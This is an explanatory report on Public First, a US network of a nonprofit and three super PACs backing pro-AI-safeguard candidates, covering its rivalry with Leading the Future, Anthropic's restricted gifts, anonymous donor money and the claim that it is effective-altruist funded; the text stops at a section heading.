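# Public First and the claim that AI-safety election money is effective-altruist money

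## What is Public First, and why was it set up?

Public First is an American political network, made up of the nonprofit Public First Action and three super PACs, that supports election candidates who favour safeguards on artificial intelligence. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, launched it in November 2025. They set it up largely in response to Leading the Future, a rival network through which technology investors had begun to organise against candidates who wanted stricter AI laws. Some critics describe Public First as an instrument of the effective altruism movement, and others as an instrument of Anthropic, the AI company that is its largest known donor.

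A super PAC (political action committee) may raise and spend unlimited sums to help or hurt a candidate. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns, as SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explained, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit "social welfare" organisation. It may do some election work as long as that is not its primary activity, and it does not have to name its donors. If it passes money to a super PAC, voters can see the nonprofit's name but not its donors' names. Campaigners call this dark money, which Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) defines as election spending by groups that do not disclose where their money comes from.

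Preemption happens when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress had passed no general AI law by mid-2026, but New York and California had passed their own. A federal law that preempted the states could therefore either replace their rules with stronger ones or remove them and put nothing in their place.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the resources available. Many of its donors and members treat catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. The largest funder associated with it is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a news report that called the movement divisive in Silicon Valley, partly because it focuses on worst-case scenarios, and noted that its opponents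 there speak of "doomers". The report also said that nonprofits with ties to the movement champion some of the safeguards now in dispute.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, three months before Public First, with more than $100 million in commitments. Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), a reprint of the launch announcement, lists the first backers: the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. Its two leaders are Zac Moffatt, who runs Targeted Victory, a consulting firm with Republican clients, and Josh Vlasto, who worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo.

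The fund kept growing. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported a total of $125 million by the end of 2025, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported more than $140 million by April for the group and its affiliates. Both totals come from the network itself. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported just over $75 million as late as June. The gap is probably due to pledges and money for affiliates that do not report to the Federal Election Commission. Very few people supply the money. In the first quarter of 2026, the main super PAC took in $25 million, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Another large donor, Greg Brockman, has since told OpenAI staff that he has no plans to give another $25 million, as Stan (2026) reported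 in October in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

The main super PAC funds two party arms, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Each received $5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), another $10 million in the second. The super PAC also has a nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI. According to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026), the two organisations are trying to find allies in the next Congress who will pass a national AI framework and, in the meantime, to persuade voters that AI is good for the economy.

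The founders took the model from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Vlasto is a spokesman for Fairshake, and Andreessen Horowitz was among its largest donors, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) noted in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. Fairshake put about $200 million into races on both sides. The commentator Daniel Eth explains in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that its ads do not mention crypto. They praise or attack a candidate over the issues that voters in that race care about most, such as health care or inflation. This warns other politicians that voting for regulation might hurt their own election chances, without changing anyone's mind about the industry. Fairshake helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic, and spent $10 million against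 Katie Porter in a California Senate primary that she lost. A law on stablecoins, a kind of digital currency, followed. It is hard to tell how much of this Fairshake caused (Brown was a Democrat in a state that Donald Trump carried easily), but the AI investors evidently thought the approach worth copying.

They say they want a single set of national rules for AI. At the launch, Moffatt and Vlasto warned of opponents who wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation", meaning different rules in different states. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had earlier supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The House of Representatives put the moratorium in its 2025 budget bill, but the Senate removed it after members of both parties objected. Influencing elections was a slower way to get a Congress that would act differently.

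### The founders and their reasons

Carson was already working on the other side of that argument. He had represented eastern Oklahoma in the House for two terms, lost a Senate race in 2004, and later worked at the Department of Defense and served as president of the University of Tulsa. While at Tulsa, he co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit whose funders include philanthropies associated with the founders of eBay and Facebook. He left the university in May 2025 to run it full time. Mollenkamp reports in *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI*, a profile for CQ-Roll Call, that Carson used the post to oppose preemption in Congress and President Trump's executive order directing federal agencies to sue states with certain AI laws or withhold funds from them.

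He and Stewart announced Public First in late November with a target of $50 million. In their press release, quoted in Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*, they promised to support candidates against those who would "buy their way out of sensible AI regulation". They referred to "anti-safeguard super PACs" in the plural. Leading the Future was the largest, but Meta had also started two, one for California and one for other states, according to Urwin in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*.

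Stewart said his reason was that "we've seen what happens when government fails to act on other emerging technologies" and that with AI "we can't afford to make the same missteps." Carson spoke of "guarding against risks to our children, jobs, national security, and humanity". In the CQ-Roll Call profile, he described two sets of worries. One was about present harms, such as chatbots that damage children or students who stop thinking for themselves. The other was about "misaligned" AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend and that people can no longer control. He has come to see the two as connected. He argues that if AI weakens schools, public debate and democratic institutions now, those institutions will be less able to deal with a misaligned system later. He said he and Stewart would back candidates who want "reasonable guardrails" and who believe that "we shouldn't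 sell our best chips to China".

The $50 million target was half of what Leading the Future had on its first day. Carson argues that the fight is winnable anyway because of public opinion. In the launch statement he cited "overwhelming voter support for guardrails", and in a talk, *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, he said that AI is "in fact deeply unpopular" and that every poll finds 70 to 90 percent of Americans sceptical of it and keen to see heavy regulation. That range is somewhat high. The poll that Anthropic quoted when it made its first donation found that 69 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and Urwin cites a Pew survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Both polls still support Carson's broader point that many Americans are wary of AI, and Urwin notes that Republicans and Democrats hardly differ on the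 Pew question.

In the week after the launch, Eth, who favours regulation, argued that popularity can make up for having less money. Political spending has diminishing returns, because the first ads make an unknown candidate known and later ones add less, so a group with half the budget has more than half the effect. More important, a politician with rich donors on both sides of an issue can side with the voters instead of having to choose between voters and donors. And when two large funds fight over AI, the press covers the fight, more voters think about the issue, and the side they agree with gains. Eth had earlier predicted that the AI industry would reach something close to the crypto industry's political dominance, but he thought Public First had changed that.

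The weakness is that voters may want AI regulated but still choose a candidate based on rent or immigration. The Fairshake method was designed for such voters, since it doesn't require them to think about the industry's issue. By July 2026, Axios had concluded from the primaries that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

Carson describes the group's purpose more as protecting politicians who support AI safeguards than as winning arguments. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) quoted his promise at the end of June: "No elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards." By then, the group said it had raised $80 million, well above its original target.

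### How the network fits together

The founders first announced a nonprofit and two super PACs, one for each party. A third super PAC, for candidates of either party, registered on 12 December 2025, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks technology money in politics. Its name is Public First PAC, and since reporters also use "Public First" for the nonprofit and for the whole network, the labels are easy to mix up. The two networks have nearly the same parts:

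| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Brad Carson, Chris Stewart | Zac Moffatt, Josh Vlasto |
| Nonprofit | Public First Action | Build American AI |
| Bipartisan super PAC | Public First PAC | Leading the Future |
| Democratic arm | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Think Big |
| Republican arm | Defending Our Values PAC | American Mission |

According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, Carson leads the Democratic arm of Public First and Stewart leads the Republican one. The split presumably spares candidates in each party the embarrassment of help from a group that also supports the other party's candidates.

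Most of the money goes first to Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. The nonprofit can spend the money itself, on public education or on ads about bills before Congress, or give some to the super PACs, which buy ads for and against candidates. A super PAC's report to the Federal Election Commission then lists the nonprofit as the source, not the original donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* counted at least $5.5 million that had moved this way. In the second quarter of 2026, Jobs and Democracy PAC alone received nearly $10 million from Public First Action. Anthropic, which has named itself as a donor, has given the nonprofit $40 million in two gifts and states that the nonprofit cannot use them to influence elections.

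Donors can also give directly to a super PAC, which discloses their names. Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million this way between April and June 2026, much of it from Anthropic employees. It passes most of its money to the party arms. In the first quarter it gave $740,000 to the Democratic arm and $300,000 to the Republican arm, and in the second quarter it gave the Democratic arm another $3.3 million.

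Although the two groups look similar in the table, they have different kinds of main fund. Public First's is its nonprofit. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, but its main fund is a super PAC that reports its donors, so anyone can look up what Andreessen Horowitz gave.

### What each side wants from Congress

Anthropic (2026), in announcing its first donation, set out four policy priorities of Public First Action:

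- transparency rules for frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most powerful models, so that the public can see how they manage risks;
- a strong federal framework for AI, and no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards;
- export controls on AI chips, to keep the United States ahead of authoritarian rivals;
- targeted regulation of the most pressing dangers, which it names as AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

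This list leaves out children and jobs, which Carson and Stewart emphasize in public. Both do appear in the questionnaire that Public First Action prepared for candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), the questionnaire covers transparency, children, the workforce, national security, whistleblower protection, and the balance between federal and state power.

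Leading the Future's platform is much less specific. In its launch announcement, the network commits to opposing "policies that stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority", or keep the benefits of AI from reaching people. The announcement does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, or any duty on developers to disclose how they handle risk. Both networks cite rivalry with China, but Moffatt and Vlasto use it to argue for rapid development under light rules, while Carson and Stewart want to stop selling China the best chips.

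CNBC found that both networks accept some guardrails and overlap on protecting children online. They disagree most sharply over preemption, though part of that disagreement is about timing. Vlasto wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" and denies being against state laws. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach. One of Public First Action's first ads praised a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would write Trump's call for a national framework into law.

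They disagree about what should happen until Congress agrees on a law, and how strong a federal law must be before it may override state laws. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs his party's AI commission in the House, said members of both parties disapprove of "preempting with nothing". Public First's position is close to Lieu's. Leading the Future's is harder to pin down. It supports New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents, in the form the governor signed. That version has weaker reporting duties and penalties than the original and is closer to California's law. Yet the group spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had pushed for the stronger version.

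## Where does Public First's money come from?

Anthropic is the only publicly named donor to Public First's nonprofit. A few individuals have also given to the super PACs under their own names, and most of that money came from Anthropic employees. But if the totals Public First announces are right, most of its money came from donors whose names are not public.

Those totals come from the group's leaders. The super PACs report regularly to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but the nonprofit does not, so FEC filings can confirm how much the nonprofit gave to the super PACs but not how much it received.

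### The group's own totals

In February 2026, Carson told the *New York Times* that his group had raised nearly $50 million. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that a spokesperson did not answer when Transformer later asked whether Carson meant the nonprofit or the super PACs. In April, Carson told Axios that Public First Action had more than $50 million in hand. By then it had sent about $5.5 million to its super PACs, so if his statement was accurate, it must have raised at least $55 million.

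The total of more than $80 million announced at the end of June included $20 million from the previous ten days, according to Axios. The organisers credited a backlash against super PACs that were attacking supporters of regulation. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million. Filings show that individuals gave Public First's super PACs only about $4.3 million in the whole election cycle, so nearly all of the $20 million must have gone to the nonprofit.

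Anthropic gave a second $20 million in July. Adding that brings the total past $100 million. Some of this will become easier to check because nonprofits of this kind must report their total fundraising to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet.

Roughly $56 million to $60 million of the $80 million June figure, or at least two-thirds, came from unnamed donors. Subtracting Anthropic's first gift leaves $60 million. The lower estimate also subtracts $4.3 million from named individuals, in case the $80 million included direct gifts to the super PACs, which is unclear.

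### Anthropic's two gifts

When Anthropic announced its first $20 million on 12 February, most of the press took it for election money. Rozen (2026) wrote in the Reuters report *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* that the company would spend the money "to back U.S. political candidates". Bloomberg Law made the same claim in its headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). So did articles in the *Washington Post* and in Transformer, which later admitted it.

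The mistake was easy to make. In its announcement, Anthropic said the gift would support public education about AI, but it also complained that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations" on the other side, and it mentioned no limit on using the money in elections. Five days later, the nonprofit began moving large sums to its super PACs. Citation Needed lists transfers totaling $5.5 million between 17 and 24 February.

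In April, an Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Anthropic disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law barring government contractors from making political contributions. That law is a plausible reason for the restriction, although the spokesperson described the gift as support for the nonprofit's work to educate the public and promote safe AI.

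Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier reports. Transformer argued that the confusion probably helped the group. If politicians believed that a fast-growing AI company was paying for campaign ads, they would be less afraid to support regulation, and other donors might decide the group was worth backing. Transformer suggested that without Anthropic's money, Public First might be a "paper tiger". At that point its super PACs had disclosed $3.48 million in spending. The suspicion was reasonable in April but did not hold up, since by late October the nonprofit had given the super PACs about seven times that amount.

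In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) stated that it had made both gifts only for the nonprofit's work on education and policy, and that they "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", whether at federal, state or local level. This was broader and much more explicit than its April statement, which covered only federal elections. The inclusion of state elections could matter because Rozen named Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, as a candidate whom the group was backing.

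The only public evidence for the restriction is Anthropic's own statements, and outsiders cannot trace a particular dollar through the nonprofit's accounts. Later coverage mostly got the point right, including Axios's report on the July gift and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept. Citation Needed, however, still describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. By the group's own figures, the company's $40 million is at most about 40 percent of the total. Anthropic is easily the largest known donor, but "chiefly" overstates its share, and it describes the super PACs poorly if the restriction held.

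### Donors who gave under their own names

The table combines the named donors' gifts to all three super PACs, up to 30 September 2026. It draws on Public First PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) and on the FEC data in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) and tracker for Public First PAC.

| Donor | Employer in the filings | Total |
|---|---|---|
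| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $1,005,000 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic (chief executive) | $1,000,000 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $600,000 |
| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 |
| Todor Markov | Meta | $100,000 |
| Girish Sastry | Self-employed | $75,000 |
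| Steven Adler | Clear-Eyed AI | $10,000 |

A few others gave $5,000 or less, including Adam Jermyn of Anthropic and Dillon Bowen of OpenAI. Leike leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Cohen studies AI policy at Berkeley. Transformer linked several of these donors to effective altruism.

Anthropic's staff gave about $3.4 million of the $4.3 million from individuals, or nearly four-fifths. The restriction on the company's gifts does not apply to these donations because the staff gave their own money. They gave it directly to committees whose purpose is to influence elections. This is the clearest route by which money from people at Anthropic reached the campaigns.

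Most of it came just before the New York primary in which Alex Bores, the state assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, was running. Between 8 and 11 June, Lofgren, Leike, Joseph, Kravec and Woolverton together gave Public First PAC $2.4 million. On 12 June the PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm, which was spending heavily to support Bores. Given the timing, the donors probably at least knew about the race, but the filings do not prove that they meant their money for Bores.

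### The $24.3 million from the nonprofit

The named individuals supplied only a small part of what the super PACs had to spend. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for Bellingcat, used FEC filings to add up what Public First Action had given each of them by late October:

| Recipient | From Public First Action |
|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Democratic arm) | $15.4 million |
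| Defending Our Values PAC (Republican arm) | $7.9 million |
| Public First PAC (bipartisan) | $1.0 million |
| Total | $24.3 million |

The three super PACs reported raising about $34 million between them by the end of September. Some $4.3 million of that is double counting, because Public First PAC passed it on to the two party arms. Of the remaining $29.7 million or so, the nonprofit supplied a little over 80 percent and individuals about 15 percent. (The donors that Transformer's tracker lists for Jobs and Democracy PAC come to roughly $1 million less than the committee's reported total, so a small part remains unexplained.)

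Most of Defending Our Values PAC's money is easy to overlook in its official filing. In early June, the PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) showed $461,000 in contributions for the year, with $161,000 from individuals and $300,000 from Public First PAC. Another $4.87 million, about nine-tenths of the total, appears further down under "other federal receipts", a line for items such as dividends and interest. That amount matches what Transformer's tracker attributes to Public First Action.

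The super PACs also keep very little in reserve, with less than $1.8 million in cash between them at the end of September. The nonprofit seems to hold the reserves and release them when they are needed for a race, so opponents and voters can learn little from the filings about how much the network could still spend.

If the nonprofit obeyed Anthropic's restriction, the $24.3 million must have come from its other donors, none of whom has been publicly named. This is quite possible, since by the group's figures those donors had given around $60 million by the end of June. They could be foundations, technology investors or more Anthropic employees, this time giving privately. Public First Action has a policy of not commenting on its donors.

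### How a restricted gift can still help

Election work cannot be the nonprofit's primary activity. As Transformer notes, people usually take this to mean that election work must make up less than half of the nonprofit's spending, though a cautious organisation might stay well below that. A gift that cannot be spent on election work may therefore still allow more of it, by raising the nonprofit's total spending.

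If other donors gave the nonprofit $60 million and it spent all of it, just under $30 million could go to elections under the usual reading of the rule. If Anthropic gave another $40 million and the nonprofit spent all of that on public education, total spending would rise to $100 million, and the ceiling on election work would rise to just under $50 million. Other donors would have to supply all of the election money, but they could now direct most of their $60 million to it, because Anthropic would have paid for the education.

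This is an inference from the tax rule, and there is no public evidence that the group plans its budget this way. It also assumes that a transfer to a super PAC counts in full as election work. By the group's figures, the $24.3 million would have been within the limit even without Anthropic's gifts, provided that the nonprofit spent at least as much of the other donors' money on education. Anthropic's gifts would have spared those donors that expense. The restriction can therefore be genuine and still leave the network with more to spend on candidates than it would have had without the gifts.

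The boundary between education and campaigning is not very clear either. Public First Action ran an ad saying New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call and urge him to stand up for AI safeguards. Transformer notes that this does not necessarily count as political activity under the IRS definition, because the ad does not tell anyone how to vote. NOTUS reports that a nonprofit can name candidates and judge their record on AI with little disclosure, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". It is unknown whether Anthropic's money paid for any such ad. Anthropic's own wording rules out influencing the election of any candidate, which could be stricter than the tax rule, depending on how the company and the nonprofit interpret "influence".

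### The argument over secrecy

Public First Action campaigns for AI companies to be more open, and its website lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among its policy issues. Transformer argued in April that this conflicts with a structure that keeps most of its own donors anonymous. The criticism carries some weight because Transformer is no ally of the AI industry's super PACs, and it accepted that many 501(c)(4)s have little need to name their donors when they hold events or commission polls. It objected to using a 501(c)(4) to fund super PACs, which the law otherwise requires to disclose their donors. At the time, it knew of no other AI nonprofit funding super PACs this way.

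Cohen, whose $500,000 made him the largest named donor at that point, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He said he gave to the super PAC to counteract the AI industry's political spending. The practice is common, as Transformer also said, but that doesn't answer the charge that Public First acted inconsistently.

A better defence is that rules for AI developers are supposed to help the public judge whether a powerful system is dangerous, while campaign finance rules are supposed to prevent corruption and show voters who is trying to persuade them. A group can want the first kind of transparency without having promised the second. Transformer made this distinction itself but still thought the secrecy weakened Public First, because the group regularly accuses Leading the Future of concealing its real aims. That seems fair, since the accusation is less convincing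 when Public First refuses to say who pays for its own advertisements.

Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, argues that both networks let a few people with a stake in AI policy buy influence over it. It counts Anthropic with OpenAI, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz in a small group of AI companies and executives that has given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. That figure includes Anthropic's restricted gifts, so it is not a total for campaign spending.

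Leading the Future is clearly more open about its donors than Public First. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) shows that four people had given almost all of the money raised by the group's main super PAC by the end of March. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each. Koltai later put the network's total at $125 million.

Leading the Future's openness has limits, though. Brockman says he gives in a personal capacity, so OpenAI can say it is staying out of the midterms even though its president is one of the largest donors. Perplexity is barred from spending money on elections because it is a government contractor, but a legally separate company, Perplex AI, gave $100,000. Leading the Future also funds its nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, which, as Citation Needed notes, does not have to disclose its donors. Transformer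 thought it almost certain that Build American AI had other donors whose names are not public, though the network does not pay for elections mainly through Build American AI.

How Leading the Future's super PACs spend their money is also disputed. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this hid spending in violation of the FEC's disclosure rules, whereas the complaint against Public First is about hidden donors. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

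## Is it effective-altruist money?

Some of it probably is, but nobody outside Public First can say how much. Several people who gave to its super PACs under their own names have ties to effective altruism, and the movement's largest funder supports Carson's other organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation. No public record shows this funder, or any similar institution, giving money to the super PACs.

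Opponents who call Public First an effective-altruist front usually make several claims at once: that its named donors come from the movement, that the movement's institutions fund the super PACs, that the movement directs them, and that all this discredits the policies. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

### How the accusation developed

The complaint that effective altruists were buying influence over AI policy predates Public First by about two years. In 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Through the Horizon Institute, a nonprofit, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It had also given about $97 million to a technology think tank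 at Georgetown University, and $15.5 million that year to RAND, another think tank.

Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Critics in the article worried that these efforts, none of which involved elections, would draw Congress's attention away from present harms such as bias and loss of privacy.

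Leading the Future took up the theme as soon as it launched. Newstalk ZB's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in midterms* reports that the group's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, described the camp with effective-altruist ties as a formidable opponent that had spent a decade building think tanks and policy groups. He and Zac Moffatt told the *Wall Street Journal* that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

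In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called this force the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reported in the Fortune article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks argued rich effective altruists had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, who estimated that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. She named donors including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted fraudster who founded the failed crypto exchange FTX. Her estimate covers research as well as advocacy and appeared about two weeks before Public First launched, so it does not show how much effective-altruist money Public First has.

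The *New York Times* was more careful in its report on the launch. According to Gizmodo's *The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck*, the *Times* relied on anonymous sources and referred to "allied donors who are loosely tied to the effective altruism movement". Gizmodo read the *Times* as naming three people who seemed to be involved: Moskovitz, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. A representative of Moskovitz told Gizmodo that neither he nor his philanthropic organisations were funding the effort.

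By May 2026 Vlasto had dropped that caution. In *AI tried to bury this politician*, Nguyen (2026) asked him for The Verge about the New York race, where his group's attack ads seemed to be making Alex Bores better known. He replied that Bores was "bought and sold by Anthropic", by investors in the company, by "the Effective Altruist community" and by "a network of dark money fringe tech groups". He added that these backers wanted to "buy regulatory control of AI for themselves". The group's ads made a similar connection, pointing out that Bankman-Fried's super PAC had spent $100,000 supporting Bores in his first state assembly race in 2022, according to News Times (2026).

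Other groups that want AI regulated have faced the same accusation. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traced Humans First, which campaigns for AI rules among Trump supporters, to a project of the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from Open Philanthropy. Amy Kremer, who leads Humans First, said the group had taken no money from Moskovitz. The article also cited an estimate by the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion in six years on politics, lobbying and grants.

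That estimate is close to useless as a measure of spending on AI policy. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* puts Coefficient Giving's grants at $3.9 billion. Judging by a comparison in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that is roughly everything Coefficient Giving has ever given away. Much of that money went to causes such as global health. The $5.9 billion probably includes these grants, so most of it may have nothing to do with AI.

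### The case for the accusation

The best-documented link is through Carson, who was running Americans for Responsible Innovation when he co-founded Public First. The organisation's website lists Coefficient Giving among its supporters, along with the Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action, and individuals including Carson. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a grant of $3 million over two years, made under its programme on risks from advanced AI. Impala, a database of nonprofits, shows a 2024 grant from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. So the largest funder associated with effective altruism was helping to fund Carson's organisation when he co-founded Public First.

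Anthropic also has ties to effective altruism. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many effective-altruist readers, most of a later $580 million investment came from effective altruists and members of the overlapping "rationalist" community. Politico reported in 2023 that one of Anthropic's four board members was Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025.

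Anthropic's leaders play down this connection. Daniela Amodei has said she does not identify with the term "effective altruism", and Amanda Askell, an early employee, has said it is not "a theme of the organization". *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the movement's main online forum, quotes both remarks and calls the connection "large and obvious".

Effective altruists also supported Bores openly, starting before Public First existed. In October 2025 Eric Neyman published *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, with a link that would show the campaign that a donor cared about AI safety. He later wrote in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* that the post had argued that giving to Bores was among the most cost-effective opportunities he had ever come across. He had estimated how much each donation would raise Bores's chance of winning, and *Epistemic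 spot check*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, set out to check his figures. In June 2026 another post on the forum, *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, asked readers to canvass, host parties and donate up to the legal limit of $3,500. These appeals are good evidence that effective altruists saw the race as their cause, but they raised money for Bores's own campaign, not for Public First.

There is also a precedent from the 2022 elections, when a super PAC called Protect Our Future spent about $28 million, nearly all of it Bankman-Fried's. It spent the most on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate for the House in Oregon. The Economist's *America’s costliest House race and the ideology that made it so* reported that Bankman-Fried's $10.5 million had made this the most expensive House primary of the season so far, and that both men lived by the principles of effective altruism. Flynn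 lost. Bankman-Fried said he was trying to prevent pandemics, but critics noticed that many of the PAC's 27 candidates were friendly to cryptocurrency, the source of his fortune. The PAC denied that it served his business.

Opponents of Public First therefore have a real example of effective-altruist money in elections, one where outsiders could not easily separate the cause from the donor's business. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina had help from Protect Our Future in 2022 and, according to Citation Needed, from Public First's Democratic arm in 2026. But Protect Our Future had a single dominant donor who was openly an effective altruist, and it worked only in Democratic primaries. Public First supports both parties, and nobody has identified a similarly dominant donor to its super PACs.

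### The named donors

The evidence for the claim is strongest for the people who gave under their own names. Transformer wrote in April that the six individual donors known at the time included Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren of Anthropic and others with links to effective altruism and the Bay Area AI safety community. These two groups overlap heavily, but many people who work on AI safety have never called themselves effective altruists, and working at Anthropic does not make someone an effective altruist. Nobody has published a donor-by-donor account of who belongs to the movement.

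Donors may also have reasons that don't come from effective altruism. Michael Cohen gave because he was alarmed by the AI industry's political spending, and many people outside the movement would share that alarm. Most of the super PACs' money came through the nonprofit rather than from named individuals, so its source would still be unknown even if every named donor were a committed effective altruist.

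Transformer is itself connected to the movement's funders through its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that Tarbell gets money from Open Philanthropy and three other funders with close ties to effective altruism, among them the EA Infrastructure Fund. The *Examiner*, a conservative outlet, presents this as a reason to distrust the reporters whose salaries Tarbell pays at other newsrooms. But Transformer published some of the most awkward facts about Public First, including its use of anonymous money and the restriction on Anthropic's first gift, which a publication trying to protect the network would be unlikely to publish. Its funding is a better reason for caution where its coverage is sympathetic, as when it accepts that many nonprofits have little need to name their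 donors.

### Money from effective-altruist institutions

No effective-altruist foundation or fund appears among the named donors to the three super PACs. Coefficient Giving has supported Americans for Responsible Innovation, but that is a separate organisation, and there is no evidence that it has passed the money on. The organisation also says that its donors have no part in running it.

The denial by Moskovitz's representative is the most direct evidence against the claim, but it covered only Moskovitz and his own organisations. It also came when Public First launched, before most of the fundraising. The other large donors on Weiss-Blatt's list are not publicly known to have made a similar denial.

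Coefficient Giving also advises other donors. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Muehlhauser invited people to start right-of-centre policy groups to work on catastrophic AI risk. He wrote that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available, and that his team would recommend good applicants to "the funders we advise". A group could therefore receive money on Coefficient Giving's advice without any of it coming from Moskovitz. Public First has a Republican arm and would be an obvious candidate for such a recommendation, but there is no evidence that it sought or received one.

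Outsiders cannot determine how much of the money came from effective altruists because some of the gifts are anonymous. Effective-altruist institutions could have given most of the anonymous money or none of it. Public First could quickly answer the question by publishing a list of donors, and as long as it refuses, it cannot fairly object to people guessing.

### Whether the movement directs Public First

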